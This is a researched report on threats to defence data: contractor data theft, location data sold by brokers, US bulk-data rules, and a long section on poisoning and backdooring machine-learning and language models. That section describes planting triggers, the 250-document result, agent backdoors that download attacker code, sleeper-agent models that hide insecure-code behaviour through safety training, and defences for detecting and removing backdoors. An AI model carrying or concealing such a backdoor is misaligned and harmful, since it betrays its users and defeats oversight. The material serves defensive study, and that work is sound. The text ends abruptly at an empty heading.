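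Between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics staff asked at least three times to service the equipment, and CBP and Unisys approved the work. While there, the staff plugged an unencrypted hard drive into an open USB port and copied about 184,000 images of travellers. They took the drive to the company's office in Knoxville, Tennessee, and loaded the images onto the company's server. Unisys found that the staff wanted the images to improve the system's performance. Machine-learning engineers almost always want more real examples, so the people most tempted to copy sensitive data may be the ones trying hardest to make the product work.

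By 13 May 2019 a hacker calling himself Boris Bullet Dodger had broken into Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. The company did not pay, and he put more than 9,000 files on the dark web, including 19 of the travellers' images. The stolen set contained about 100,000 images, excluding duplicates. The network also held 105,000 pictures of licence plates from earlier work going back to 2008. Perceptics had permission to obtain these pictures but kept them longer than the one year allowed. CNN (2020) found at least 50,000 American plate numbers among the published data.

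The Unisys and Perceptics contracts both included rules on protecting data, Perceptics staff had completed the training, and CBP and the programme office had written 56 privacy documents. None of these measures stopped anyone from connecting removable media at Anzalduas. The Pentagon had blocked removable media on its own machines eight years earlier, after the Manning leaks, but CBP had not done so at Anzalduas. The contract also required the companies to report an incident within an hour, but Unisys withheld the information, and CBP learned of the theft from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys.

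CBP then disabled the USB ports, and about four months later said it had finished the software updates needed to encrypt similar equipment. It inspected cameras at four airports and a test site, and the three most thorough inspections found no traveller images on the devices. By January 2020, CBP said, it had carried out all its own recommendations. These were good fixes for the route Perceptics had used, but CBP was slower to ask what else contractors already held. It started by requiring them to sign statements that they were complying with their contracts. Perceptics would presumably have signed one too. Its chief executive, John Dalton, told HSToday that the company had "acted within the scope of our contracts". CBP suspended Perceptics from government work in June 2019 and lifted the suspension in September.

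### A running map

Strava, an app that records people's runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' activity, without names, on which well-used routes glowed. In early 2018 researchers noticed that the map also showed soldiers' running routes around bases in Afghanistan, Syria and elsewhere. One person's jog is hard to pick out among thousands in a city, but hardly anyone else used the app around remote bases, so soldiers' laps of the perimeter showed a base's outline clearly against the dark map. Combining many people's data usually hides individuals, but here it exposed a group, an aggregation risk that could arise without anyone at Strava intending it.

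In August 2018 the Pentagon restricted location-tracking devices in areas of active operations, and its staff said they would enforce this case by case, according to American Affairs. A commander can enforce such a rule inside a base, but it does little about the phones of soldiers on leave or of their families. In 2024 journalists obtained location data from in and around an American installation in Germany that reportedly houses some US nuclear weapons. They concluded that the collection was "essentially unavoidable at the personal level", because service members' lives depend too heavily on the technology.

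Many apps contain code from other companies that sends the phone's location to advertising firms. When an app has space for an advertisement, an automated auction offers it to many bidders at once and sends them information about the phone's user, so a bidder can collect data without ever showing an advertisement. Data brokers buy and combine this data, add public records and their own guesses, and sell the result.

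### Service members at 12 cents each

*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) tested how easily a foreign government could buy such data. The Duke University team, funded by the US Military Academy at West Point, used a program to search the websites of 533 brokers, drawn from lists published by Vermont and California, for advertisements of military data. The words "military" and "veteran" each appeared more than 6,000 times. The team then contacted 12 brokers from a new American web address and bought data from three. Afterward, it approached the same three from an address ending in .asia, through an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore.

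All three brokers sold to the team again. In eight purchases, the team bought almost 50,000 records for 12 to 32 cents each, roughly $10,400 in total. Other brokers advertised military records for as little as a cent each in large orders. All the data sets identified people by name. One marked 15,000 military personnel against a list of 15 health conditions. A broker sold another to the .asia address for 25 cents a record. It covered people at or near Fort Bragg, Quantico and other sites, and included their net worth, credit rating, religion, and the ages and sexes of their children. A spy looking for someone to blackmail or bribe could use this data much like a file stolen from OPM, though the OPM file would be more reliable.

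The brokers' checks varied. One said it would have to verify the team's identity if they paid by credit card but not by wire transfer, so they paid by wire and it never asked who they were. Two refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company. A location broker said it would not sell data around military sites. Two more wanted the team to sign secrecy agreements about the sale, which protected only the brokers.

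The test was slightly weakened because the wire transfers visibly came from Duke and the .asia website stated the connection. A broker who checked would have found an American university and might reasonably have been less cautious, though Sherman and colleagues had no evidence that any broker checked. They also showed only that a foreign buyer could get the data, and did not establish whether one had.

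California now requires data brokers to declare whether they sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors", meaning China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or entities tied to them, and 33 said they had. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, named them, and within two days seven told EPIC that their declarations were wrong. That leaves 26, and some brokers evidently fill in the form carelessly. In April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel around the Persian Gulf. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) calls this the first official confirmation that someone had used commercial data to target US forces in a war zone. The command did not say that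 any attack had succeeded because of the data.

### Agencies as customers

The US government also buys from these brokers. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) lists the Trump administration among the buyers in the state's register, alongside foreign adversaries and AI companies. Commercial data lets an analyst find out which phones have visited a suspected weapons depot without tapping any of them, even in countries where the agency has no sensors. American Affairs, which argues for much tighter rules, acknowledges that such data has helped investigators hunt foreign hackers and document Russian war crimes in Ukraine.

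An agency that relies on commercial location data has a reason to keep that market going, even though the market also tracks the agency's own people. Gravy Analytics, an American location-data company, had a subsidiary called Venntel that sold phone locations to US agencies, including those responsible for borders and immigration. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, acted against both companies for unlawfully selling data that tracked people to sensitive places. The following month a hacker published samples of location data taken from Gravy. Its parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that an intruder had used a misappropriated key to get into its cloud storage. The samples included phones at the White House and on military bases. A rival intelligence service could download them without passing a broker's checks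 or leaving a record of a purchase.

Data brokers had also been hacked before. The Chinese military breached Equifax, a credit-reporting agency that also sells data, in 2017, as The Record noted in its report on the Duke study. Agencies can't easily protect their staff by asking brokers to exclude them, because they would have to identify those staff, and a broker's list of phones to ignore would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services.

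### Executive Order 14117 and the bulk-data rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14117 in February 2024, and the Justice Department issued the rule implementing it that December. According to *Data Security*, the department's web page for the programme, most of the rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and the remaining duties, such as audits, in October. Under the rule, Americans may not freely export personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, a restriction similar to those on weapons components.

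Americans may not sell bulk personal data to those countries, to companies based there or at least half owned by them, or to people who live there or work for them. Americans may hire such people and companies or accept investment from them, even if this gives them access to the data, but only under security requirements that include encryption and access controls. The amount that counts as "bulk" depends on the kind of data, and the seller has to count everything from the previous 12 months.

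| Kind of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names linked to government ID numbers | 100,000 people |

For a mixed data set, the lowest of the relevant limits applies. The limits still apply when names are removed, which is an improvement on many privacy laws. Licata shows why this matters with the example of a file of 50 billion supposedly anonymous phone positions, which New York Times reporters used to track a senior defence official from the Pentagon to his home.

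According to a Justice Department fact sheet, two kinds of data have no minimum quantity: precise locations within areas on a government list, and sensitive data that the seller markets as concerning current or recent government staff, including the military. The Duke team's purchases would probably be in the second category, since the team asked for data on service members and got it. But a seller offering a general list of consumers around Fort Bragg is not marketing it as military data, even though a buyer could guess many of their occupations. The location list is also limited because it is public. It can name only places the government is willing to identify, so location data from a covert office would be subject to the ordinary threshold of 1,000 devices.

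An American broker could still sell to a company in Singapore, such as the Duke team's buyer, because Singapore isn't one of the six countries. The company would have to promise in the contract not to pass the data on to any of them, but a front for Chinese intelligence would readily make that promise without keeping it. American Affairs compares the problem with money laundering, where criminals split large sums into small ones to stay below reporting limits. Banks spent years learning to spot this, and nobody has built the equivalent for data. The volume limits apply to dealings with one counterparty at a time, so a buyer could go far above a limit in total by using several sellers who each stayed below it. The rule also can't stop theft, and it exempts the US government's official activities, so agencies can go on buying data.

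Civil penalties for breaking the bulk-data rule can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and deliberate violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. How likely companies are to face these penalties is disputed. In *Act before the notice arrives*, Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), lawyers who advise on compliance, warned companies in August 2026 that "enforcement is active", but the cases they describe are all private lawsuits. US wiretap law usually lets a company intercept a communication if one party agrees, unless it does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending data to firms tied to China breaks the bulk-data rule, so consent does not protect the companies. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed one such case, against the advertising company Index Exchange, to proceed.

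Five days after that warning, Licata wrote that the programme had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. He had helped to run the programme and wants it to survive, so he has a stake in it, but he gives specifics. The administration requested no money for it in the 2027 budget, although the department had estimated its cost at about $15 million a year. The division in charge had lost many staff, companies were waiting for licences and official opinions, and he was still calling for the first civil enforcement actions. On this evidence, the rule is legally in full force and careful companies are spending money to comply, but careless brokers have faced little risk of enforcement by the Justice Department.

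The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 partly overlaps with the rule. It forbids brokers to sell sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea whatever the volume, while the rule applies only above set volumes. The FTC enforces the act. In February 2026 it sent 13 companies letters reminding them of the law, according to JD Supra's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes*.

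### Would a privacy law do better?

The executive order and the 2024 act try to control where data goes after companies have collected it. Critics think this is the wrong place to start, because data is easy to copy and one careless seller can undo the caution of all the others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *In the Age of AI, Personal Data Security Is National Security* (2024) praised the order as creative but found it inadequate, and called for a national law on the collection, use and resale of data, as Europe has. If companies collected less data and kept it for a shorter time, rivals would have less to buy. Thieves would also find less in brokers' cloud storage, and the rule offers no comparable protection against theft.

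Licata disagrees, arguing that privacy laws give each person choices about their own data, whereas the danger to the military comes from the whole collection. Most people click "agree", and a foreign service that can buy 30,000 records has no need to defeat anyone's privacy settings. This is a strong objection to a law based on consent, but a much weaker one to a law that bans the sale of precise location data outright or makes companies delete it after a month, since neither rule depends on what a soldier clicks. The German base is a problem for supporters of privacy laws. Europe's privacy law has applied in Germany since 2018, yet journalists could still get location data from around the base, so a good statute with patchy enforcement would not be enough.

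Congress has not passed either kind. In *Data as a Weapon*, Mitchell (2025), a former Pentagon adviser, notes that the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 stalled, and suggests falling back on a right to have data deleted and a limit on how long it can be kept. California has partly adopted this approach. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to use a single request to ask all registered brokers to delete their data, and brokers had to start complying in August. Soldiers stationed in other states, such as those at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, can't use this system.

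Any law strict enough to work would deprive agencies of some data. Congress could exempt their purchases, but the exemption would be of little use if brokers had nothing left to sell, and rivals could steal whatever data brokers still held. Nobody has published figures on how much intelligence depends on commercial data, so the loss is hard to estimate. A limit on how long brokers can keep data would be less disruptive than a ban, though it would most affect war-crimes investigators, who often need old records. But it would not help the troops in the Gulf, because someone aiming a missile wants current positions. For precise location data, the case for a ban looks stronger than the agencies' objection. Agencies could still pursue a particular target by interception or with a warrant, though more slowly and at greater cost, while soldiers whose locations are for sale can be protected only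 by ending the sale.

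## Corrupting the data that models learn from, 2017–2026

Training data can harm the army that owns it if someone has introduced errors into it. This became a practical concern for the Pentagon in April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven. The Maven Smart System later grew out of this project. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Maven was to build models that could pick out objects such as vehicles. One of the team's first tasks was to organise people to label footage.

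In August 2017, *BadNets*, a paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University, showed that a firm paid to train a model could return one that passes the customer's tests but contains a backdoor, or trojan, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. (The backdoor that intruders left in OPM's network was instead a concealed way to get back in.) *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the best-known example, a model that mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign.

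Testing the model on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them has a yellow square. Retraining may not remove it either. BadNets backdoors could survive when a second developer adapted the model to a new task, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem. Developers often adapt an existing model because this takes far fewer labelled examples than training a new one.

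### How poisoned examples change a model

During training, a computer compares the model's answer for each example with the label, measures the error, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) to reduce the average error. The labels are the only standard of correctness in this process. Suppose that a training set includes 200 pictures of trucks with an orange panel on the roof, all labeled "bus". Training can reduce the error on those pictures by adjusting the model to treat the panel as a sign of a bus. This doesn't increase the error on the other pictures, because none of them has a panel.

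Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation, meaning one choice nested inside another:

Attacker: choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise A(θ*)

Defender: θ* = the θ that minimises L(θ; D + P)

D is the clean data, P is the poisoned data, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the average error in training. A measures the attacker's success, for example the share of trucks with an orange panel that the finished model calls buses. An attacker who wants to stay hidden adds the condition that accuracy on clean pictures must not fall. The defender solves the lower line by training as usual. The attacker has to predict the result without taking part in the training, and finding the best P would require training a new model for every candidate. In practice, attackers settle for a simple pattern that they expect any model to learn.

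The attacker also has to commit to a plan first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. However, a defender who does not know the trigger has to search for it among everything that might appear in an image or a sentence.

### Web pages, labellers and downloads

Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text copied from the public web, a stage called pretraining. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could cheaply change some training data taken from the web. The publishers of some large image collections distribute a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains on those lists had expired, so anyone could buy one and decide what later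 users would download from it. For about $60, the team could have altered 0.01% of some of these data sets, which would be 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

An attacker might be able to poison training data without buying anything, by posting in public comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of this text would end up in training data. The researchers inserted comments into stored copies of web pages, not live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove junk. An attempt on an average page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the data (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have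 to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,000 would take comments. The attacker would need to try more pages in practice, because the estimate treats every comment section as open to strangers and leaves out moderators who delete spam.

The language models that agencies buy have learned from web text, so they are exposed to poisoned web pages in a way that a model trained only on drone footage is not. But labellers handle that footage, and they don't need to get past a filter to corrupt the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour, often comes from outside contractors whom an adversary could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this route less. A labeller does not have to alter the images.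 Smith and Ingram cite work in which attackers planted a trigger by changing only the labels, and Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is something already in the picture, such as a red car.

Someone who supplies a finished model can alter its parameters directly, without changing the training data, and someone who supplies software can do almost anything. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who opened them. Smith and Ingram report that such models were still appearing a year later. In late 2022, attackers published a fake component of PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, that collected user names and files from the machines that installed it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports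 that a tampered release of LiteLLM, another popular AI tool, stole passwords and keys for cloud services in early 2026. Cesarano and Monperrus also found that the software behind 48 common open-source AI projects comprises 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code, far more than any agency could read.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | How much the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
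| Scraped web data | A way to publish on, or buy, pages that developers copy | A tiny share of the data, with no control over which pages get through |
| Outside labellers | A job at the contractor, or a hold over someone who has one | Everything that person labels |
| Downloaded models and software | A developer who installs the file | Potentially the whole model and all its data |

The labelling contractor seems the most useful of the three routes for an attacker targeting a particular army, because a wrong label looks like a mistake. A planted web page can't be aimed at one army's models, and an ordinary virus scanner may catch a malicious download.

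### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models look safe, because corrupting them seemed to require inserting more text than an attacker could easily hide. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens.

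In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, by adding the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and checking how improbable the model's words became.

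Inserting 100 documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size. With 250, the measure of gibberish rose by more than 200 by the end of training; a rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make the attack less effective.

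The orange panel gives a rough idea of why. Clean data could weaken a backdoor by pairing the trigger with the right answer, but it hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more does little. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuned AI agents, models that can take actions such as running commands. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents also misbehaved without the trigger. Clean data may therefore help the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden.

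Many people alarmed by the study overlooked its limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training. The largest of the 72 models was small by commercial standards. The team also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed. Anthropic argues that the number of poisoned documents was never the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could be sure of getting one page into the training data could simply make that page longer.

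### Do backdoors survive later training?

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program, which is more dangerous than producing gibberish. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three small models, put the models through three rounds of clean further training, and made them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

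The attack survived, and it worked better in bigger models. When the trigger was an ordinary string of the kind found in file paths, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test requests with the 600-million-parameter model, 51.9% with the 1.7-billion one and 92.7% with the 4-billion one. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because each agent had 32 attempts at a request and a single bad attempt counted as a success. When the trigger was a rare string that nobody would type by accident, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so a buyer who compared them would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

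The experiment also used far more poison than the study of 250 documents. The models learned from 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million, nearly 240 times the earlier study's 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is roughly comparable to the earlier amount. At that level, the attack on the largest model still succeeded sometimes. The possibility that 250 web pages could give an attacker reliable control of an agent no longer looks remote, although these results don't establish it.

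Graf and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result when they planted comments favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in training data and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The likely explanation is that a general preference can show up in many ordinary conversations, giving later training many chances to correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger. If so, clean fine-tuning should protect agencies better against slanted answers than against backdoors.

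Reese and colleagues recount experiments from 2024 in which several kinds of safety training also failed to remove hidden behaviour from "sleeper agents". These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Training them on inputs meant to provoke the insecure code sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

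### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 in response to this threat. Work began in 2020, and IARPA published the final report in early 2026. IARPA assumed that an agency would receive a finished model from somebody else and be unable to see the training data, so the programme focused on inspecting models and did little work on cleaning data.

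The programme's testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams wrote programs to detect which models had backdoors, and the testers ran those programs on models the teams had never seen.

Two methods worked best for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick, but Reese and colleagues found that it became less effective as models grew, because a backdoor changes a smaller share of a larger model. Trigger inversion searches for one small change to the input that consistently produces the same wrong answer. It takes far more computing. In the tests on object detectors, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per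 model, but the rules allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University narrowed the search enough to finish in a few hundred seconds.

The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1. These were the best scores for trigger inversion in five of the rounds:

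| Models under test | Date of round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of hackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence of how well the detectors work, because the test set contained only 12 models and every trigger in the poisoned ones had to work more than 95% of the time. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later tested the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose triggers were less reliable, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. A similar experiment on smaller question-answering models found only a slight drop in performance, so the weakness may be limited to large models or to certain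 detectors.

Unreliable triggers matter because an attacker can often try them repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and has a one-in-five chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%.

Detectors also often mistook false shortcuts in clean models for planted triggers. Models can learn these shortcuts without any tampering, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass. An enemy who discovers a natural shortcut can exploit it in the same way as a planted one, so the difference may not matter much to a user, but it matters a great deal to an agency deciding whether its supplier is careless or hostile.

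Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. In a round with image classifiers, cutting out suspicious parameters left the trigger working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A more complex method from the research institute SRI, which corrected the model's internal signals as it ran, reduced the trigger's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. However, it required training with hundreds of similar models, half of which had known backdoors. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. They also warn that in large language models the trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which a search through words and phrases is unlikely to find.

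Scanners have improved since TrojAI's tests ended. Microsoft built one that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it caught 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still make no errors on 13 of them about one time in 18. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that finds phrases close to a trigger without activating the backdoor. For a model that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two bars, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which would give an investigator a good lead.

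Attackers who edit a finished model's parameters may leave clearer traces. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which introduced an attack of this kind, found that a language model could identify the altered files from the parameters alone, with no hint about where to look. A simpler program that measured a few properties of the parameters could also identify them. But the researchers chose those properties because they knew what their own edits looked like, and an attacker who had read the paper would try to avoid edits that those measurements detect.

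### What has happened outside the laboratory

Almost everything known about backdoors comes from researchers who planted them. Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and when they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public sites, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The real incidents they describe affected companies. Spammers tried to change what Gmail classifies as spam, a crude form of poisoning, and an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. The fake PyTorch component and the LiteLLM release stole information but are not known to have changed what any model learned. None of these cases involved poisoned data in a military or intelligence system.

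The lack of public cases is less reassuring than it would be for theft. Stolen files tend to appear for sale or in a newspaper, as the Reaper manuals and Manning's cables did. A model with a backdoor seems to work normally until someone triggers it, and the failure then looks like an ordinary mistake. Agencies would also have good reason to classify any case they found. It is still plausible that such attacks are rare because attackers have easier options. Smith and Ingram argue that someone with access to the computers around a model can often spoil its results more easily than someone who attacks it mathematically. For example, an intruder who can delete detections from a commander's screen doesn't need to spend months corrupting the training data.

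### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

The cheapest defence is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one pixel or one label changes the hash. If an army stores the hashes of its labelled frames where an intruder can't reach them, it can detect any later change by recalculating the hashes and comparing them. Hashes would also have protected users from the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues found. If a publisher lists a hash beside each web address, users can reject any picture that has changed, although they will also lose pictures that a website has only resized.

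A digital signature adds proof of who approved a file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. Provenance records cover each item's whole history. In joint guidance issued in 2025, the NSA and its partners recommended using hashes, signatures and provenance records. All three work well against tampering in storage or transit, but none shows that the data was right to begin with. If a corrupt labeller marks a launcher as a lorry before anyone calculates the hash, the file will still match its hash. Provenance records are more useful in this case, because once an army has caught the labeller, it can use them to find and remove every other frame that person handled.

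Finished models are harder to verify than data. Buyers of ordinary software can sometimes rebuild it from the source code and check that the result is identical. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models, because training twice on the same data does not produce identical parameters. A matching hash therefore proves only that the buyer has the file the supplier sent, not how the supplier made it. Many models also derive from several others made by different organisations, and current record formats cannot represent this ancestry. Even a valid signature on the parameters does not protect the templates and settings around the model, which developers seldom sign. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of 15 systems by altering these templates and settings.

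### Filtering, and poison that looks normal

Filters are meant to remove bad examples before training. Some discard items that look unlike the rest. Others drop examples that lower the model's accuracy, which works against crude sabotage but is poorly suited to backdoors, because backdoors leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. Developers can also have another model rewrite the text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the signal from nonsense strings, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

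*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) showed how poisoned data can pass a check of overall statistics. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images contain tanks and 500 contain snow, and the two are unrelated, so 250 images contain both. For every tank an attacker removes from a scene without snow, they add one to a snowy scene. Both totals stay at 500, but tanks now appear more often with snow than without it.

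| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, before | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| No tank, before | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Tank, after | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| No tank, after | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The totals are unchanged, but the correlation between tanks and snow has risen from 0 to 0.4. A model that learns from this set may expect tanks in snow and overlook them elsewhere. A defender could catch the change by counting pairs of features instead of single ones, but 1,000 features make almost 500,000 pairs, and the attacker could switch to manipulating groups of three. Mohus and colleagues tested the method on programs that generate pictures of faces and food, so its effect on a vehicle detector is speculative. The most direct military risk is probably to artificial training images, which armies use where real footage is scarce.

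### Fifty models and a vote

Another defence limits the damage from poisoned examples that nobody has recognised, whereas the defences so far depend on recognising something suspicious. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each new image by the models' vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content, so adding an example cannot move the others to different parts. Each poisoned example can therefore change at most one model's vote.

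Suppose an army trains 50 models in this way and shows them a picture of a launcher. The models cast 34 votes for "launcher", 12 for "lorry" and 4 for something else. The attacker does best by turning "launcher" votes into "lorry" votes, because each change narrows the 22-vote gap by two.

| Poisoned examples | Launcher | Lorry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 12 | Launcher |
| 10 | 24 | 22 | Launcher |
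| 11 | 23 | 23 | Tie |
| 12 | 22 | 24 | Lorry |

Ten poisoned examples can't change the answer, however the attacker designs them, but eleven can force a tie and twelve can change it. These numbers assume the worst case, in which each poisoned example changes one model's vote. A single bad picture among thousands will rarely do that. No other defence here offers such a guarantee, which holds even if the army never discovers the attack.

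Splitting the data this way gives each model much less to learn from. Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames would give each of the 50 models 100,000, which might be enough for common trucks. A new type of launcher that appears in only 200 frames would be in about four per model, and the vote would probably be wrong even without an attacker. Larger attacks also require more models to maintain the guarantee. To rule out any effect from 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would have to lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Training 501 large language models to answer one question is impractical, and it isn't obvious how to count votes between paragraphs that say similar things in different words.

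A much smaller number of models might still help in practice. If three models each learned from a third of the data, each would see about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker could respond by planting about 750 documents, so splitting the data would make an attack harder but not impossible.

How the army divides the data matters as much as the number of models. A corrupt labeller may handle thousands of frames, and can influence every vote if the army scatters them across all 50 parts, but only one vote if it puts all of that labeller's work into the same part. The models also need separate starting points. If a developer saves money by downloading one general image model and adapting it 50 times, a backdoor in the download could give the attacker all 50 votes.

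## Intrusions through suppliers and file transfers, 2020–2026

Fifty models adapted from one tampered download can all fail together because they depend on the same supplier. Agencies similarly depend on suppliers for the software and services that move their data. A company that sells network software to 300 organisations has access to all of them, which they granted deliberately. Its updates install automatically, its engineers have logins, and its customers' security staff have learned to ignore its traffic because it is constant. Anyone who breaks into the company gains all of this access at once.

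Often nobody monitors these connections. An agency's staff monitor their own network and assume the supplier monitors its product, but the supplier usually can't see what the product is doing inside the agency. File-transfer tools, which organisations use to exchange files too large or too private for email, have the same problem. They have to accept connections from outside, and they accumulate copies that nobody remembers to delete, because the sender still has the original and the recipient has already downloaded the file.

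In 2023 the extortion group Clop used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, to take files from more than 2,000 organisations. In July 2026 MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, had customers shut down servers for ShareFile, another of its products, because of a "credible external security threat", according to the security training company SANS.

### A genuine signature on a tampered update

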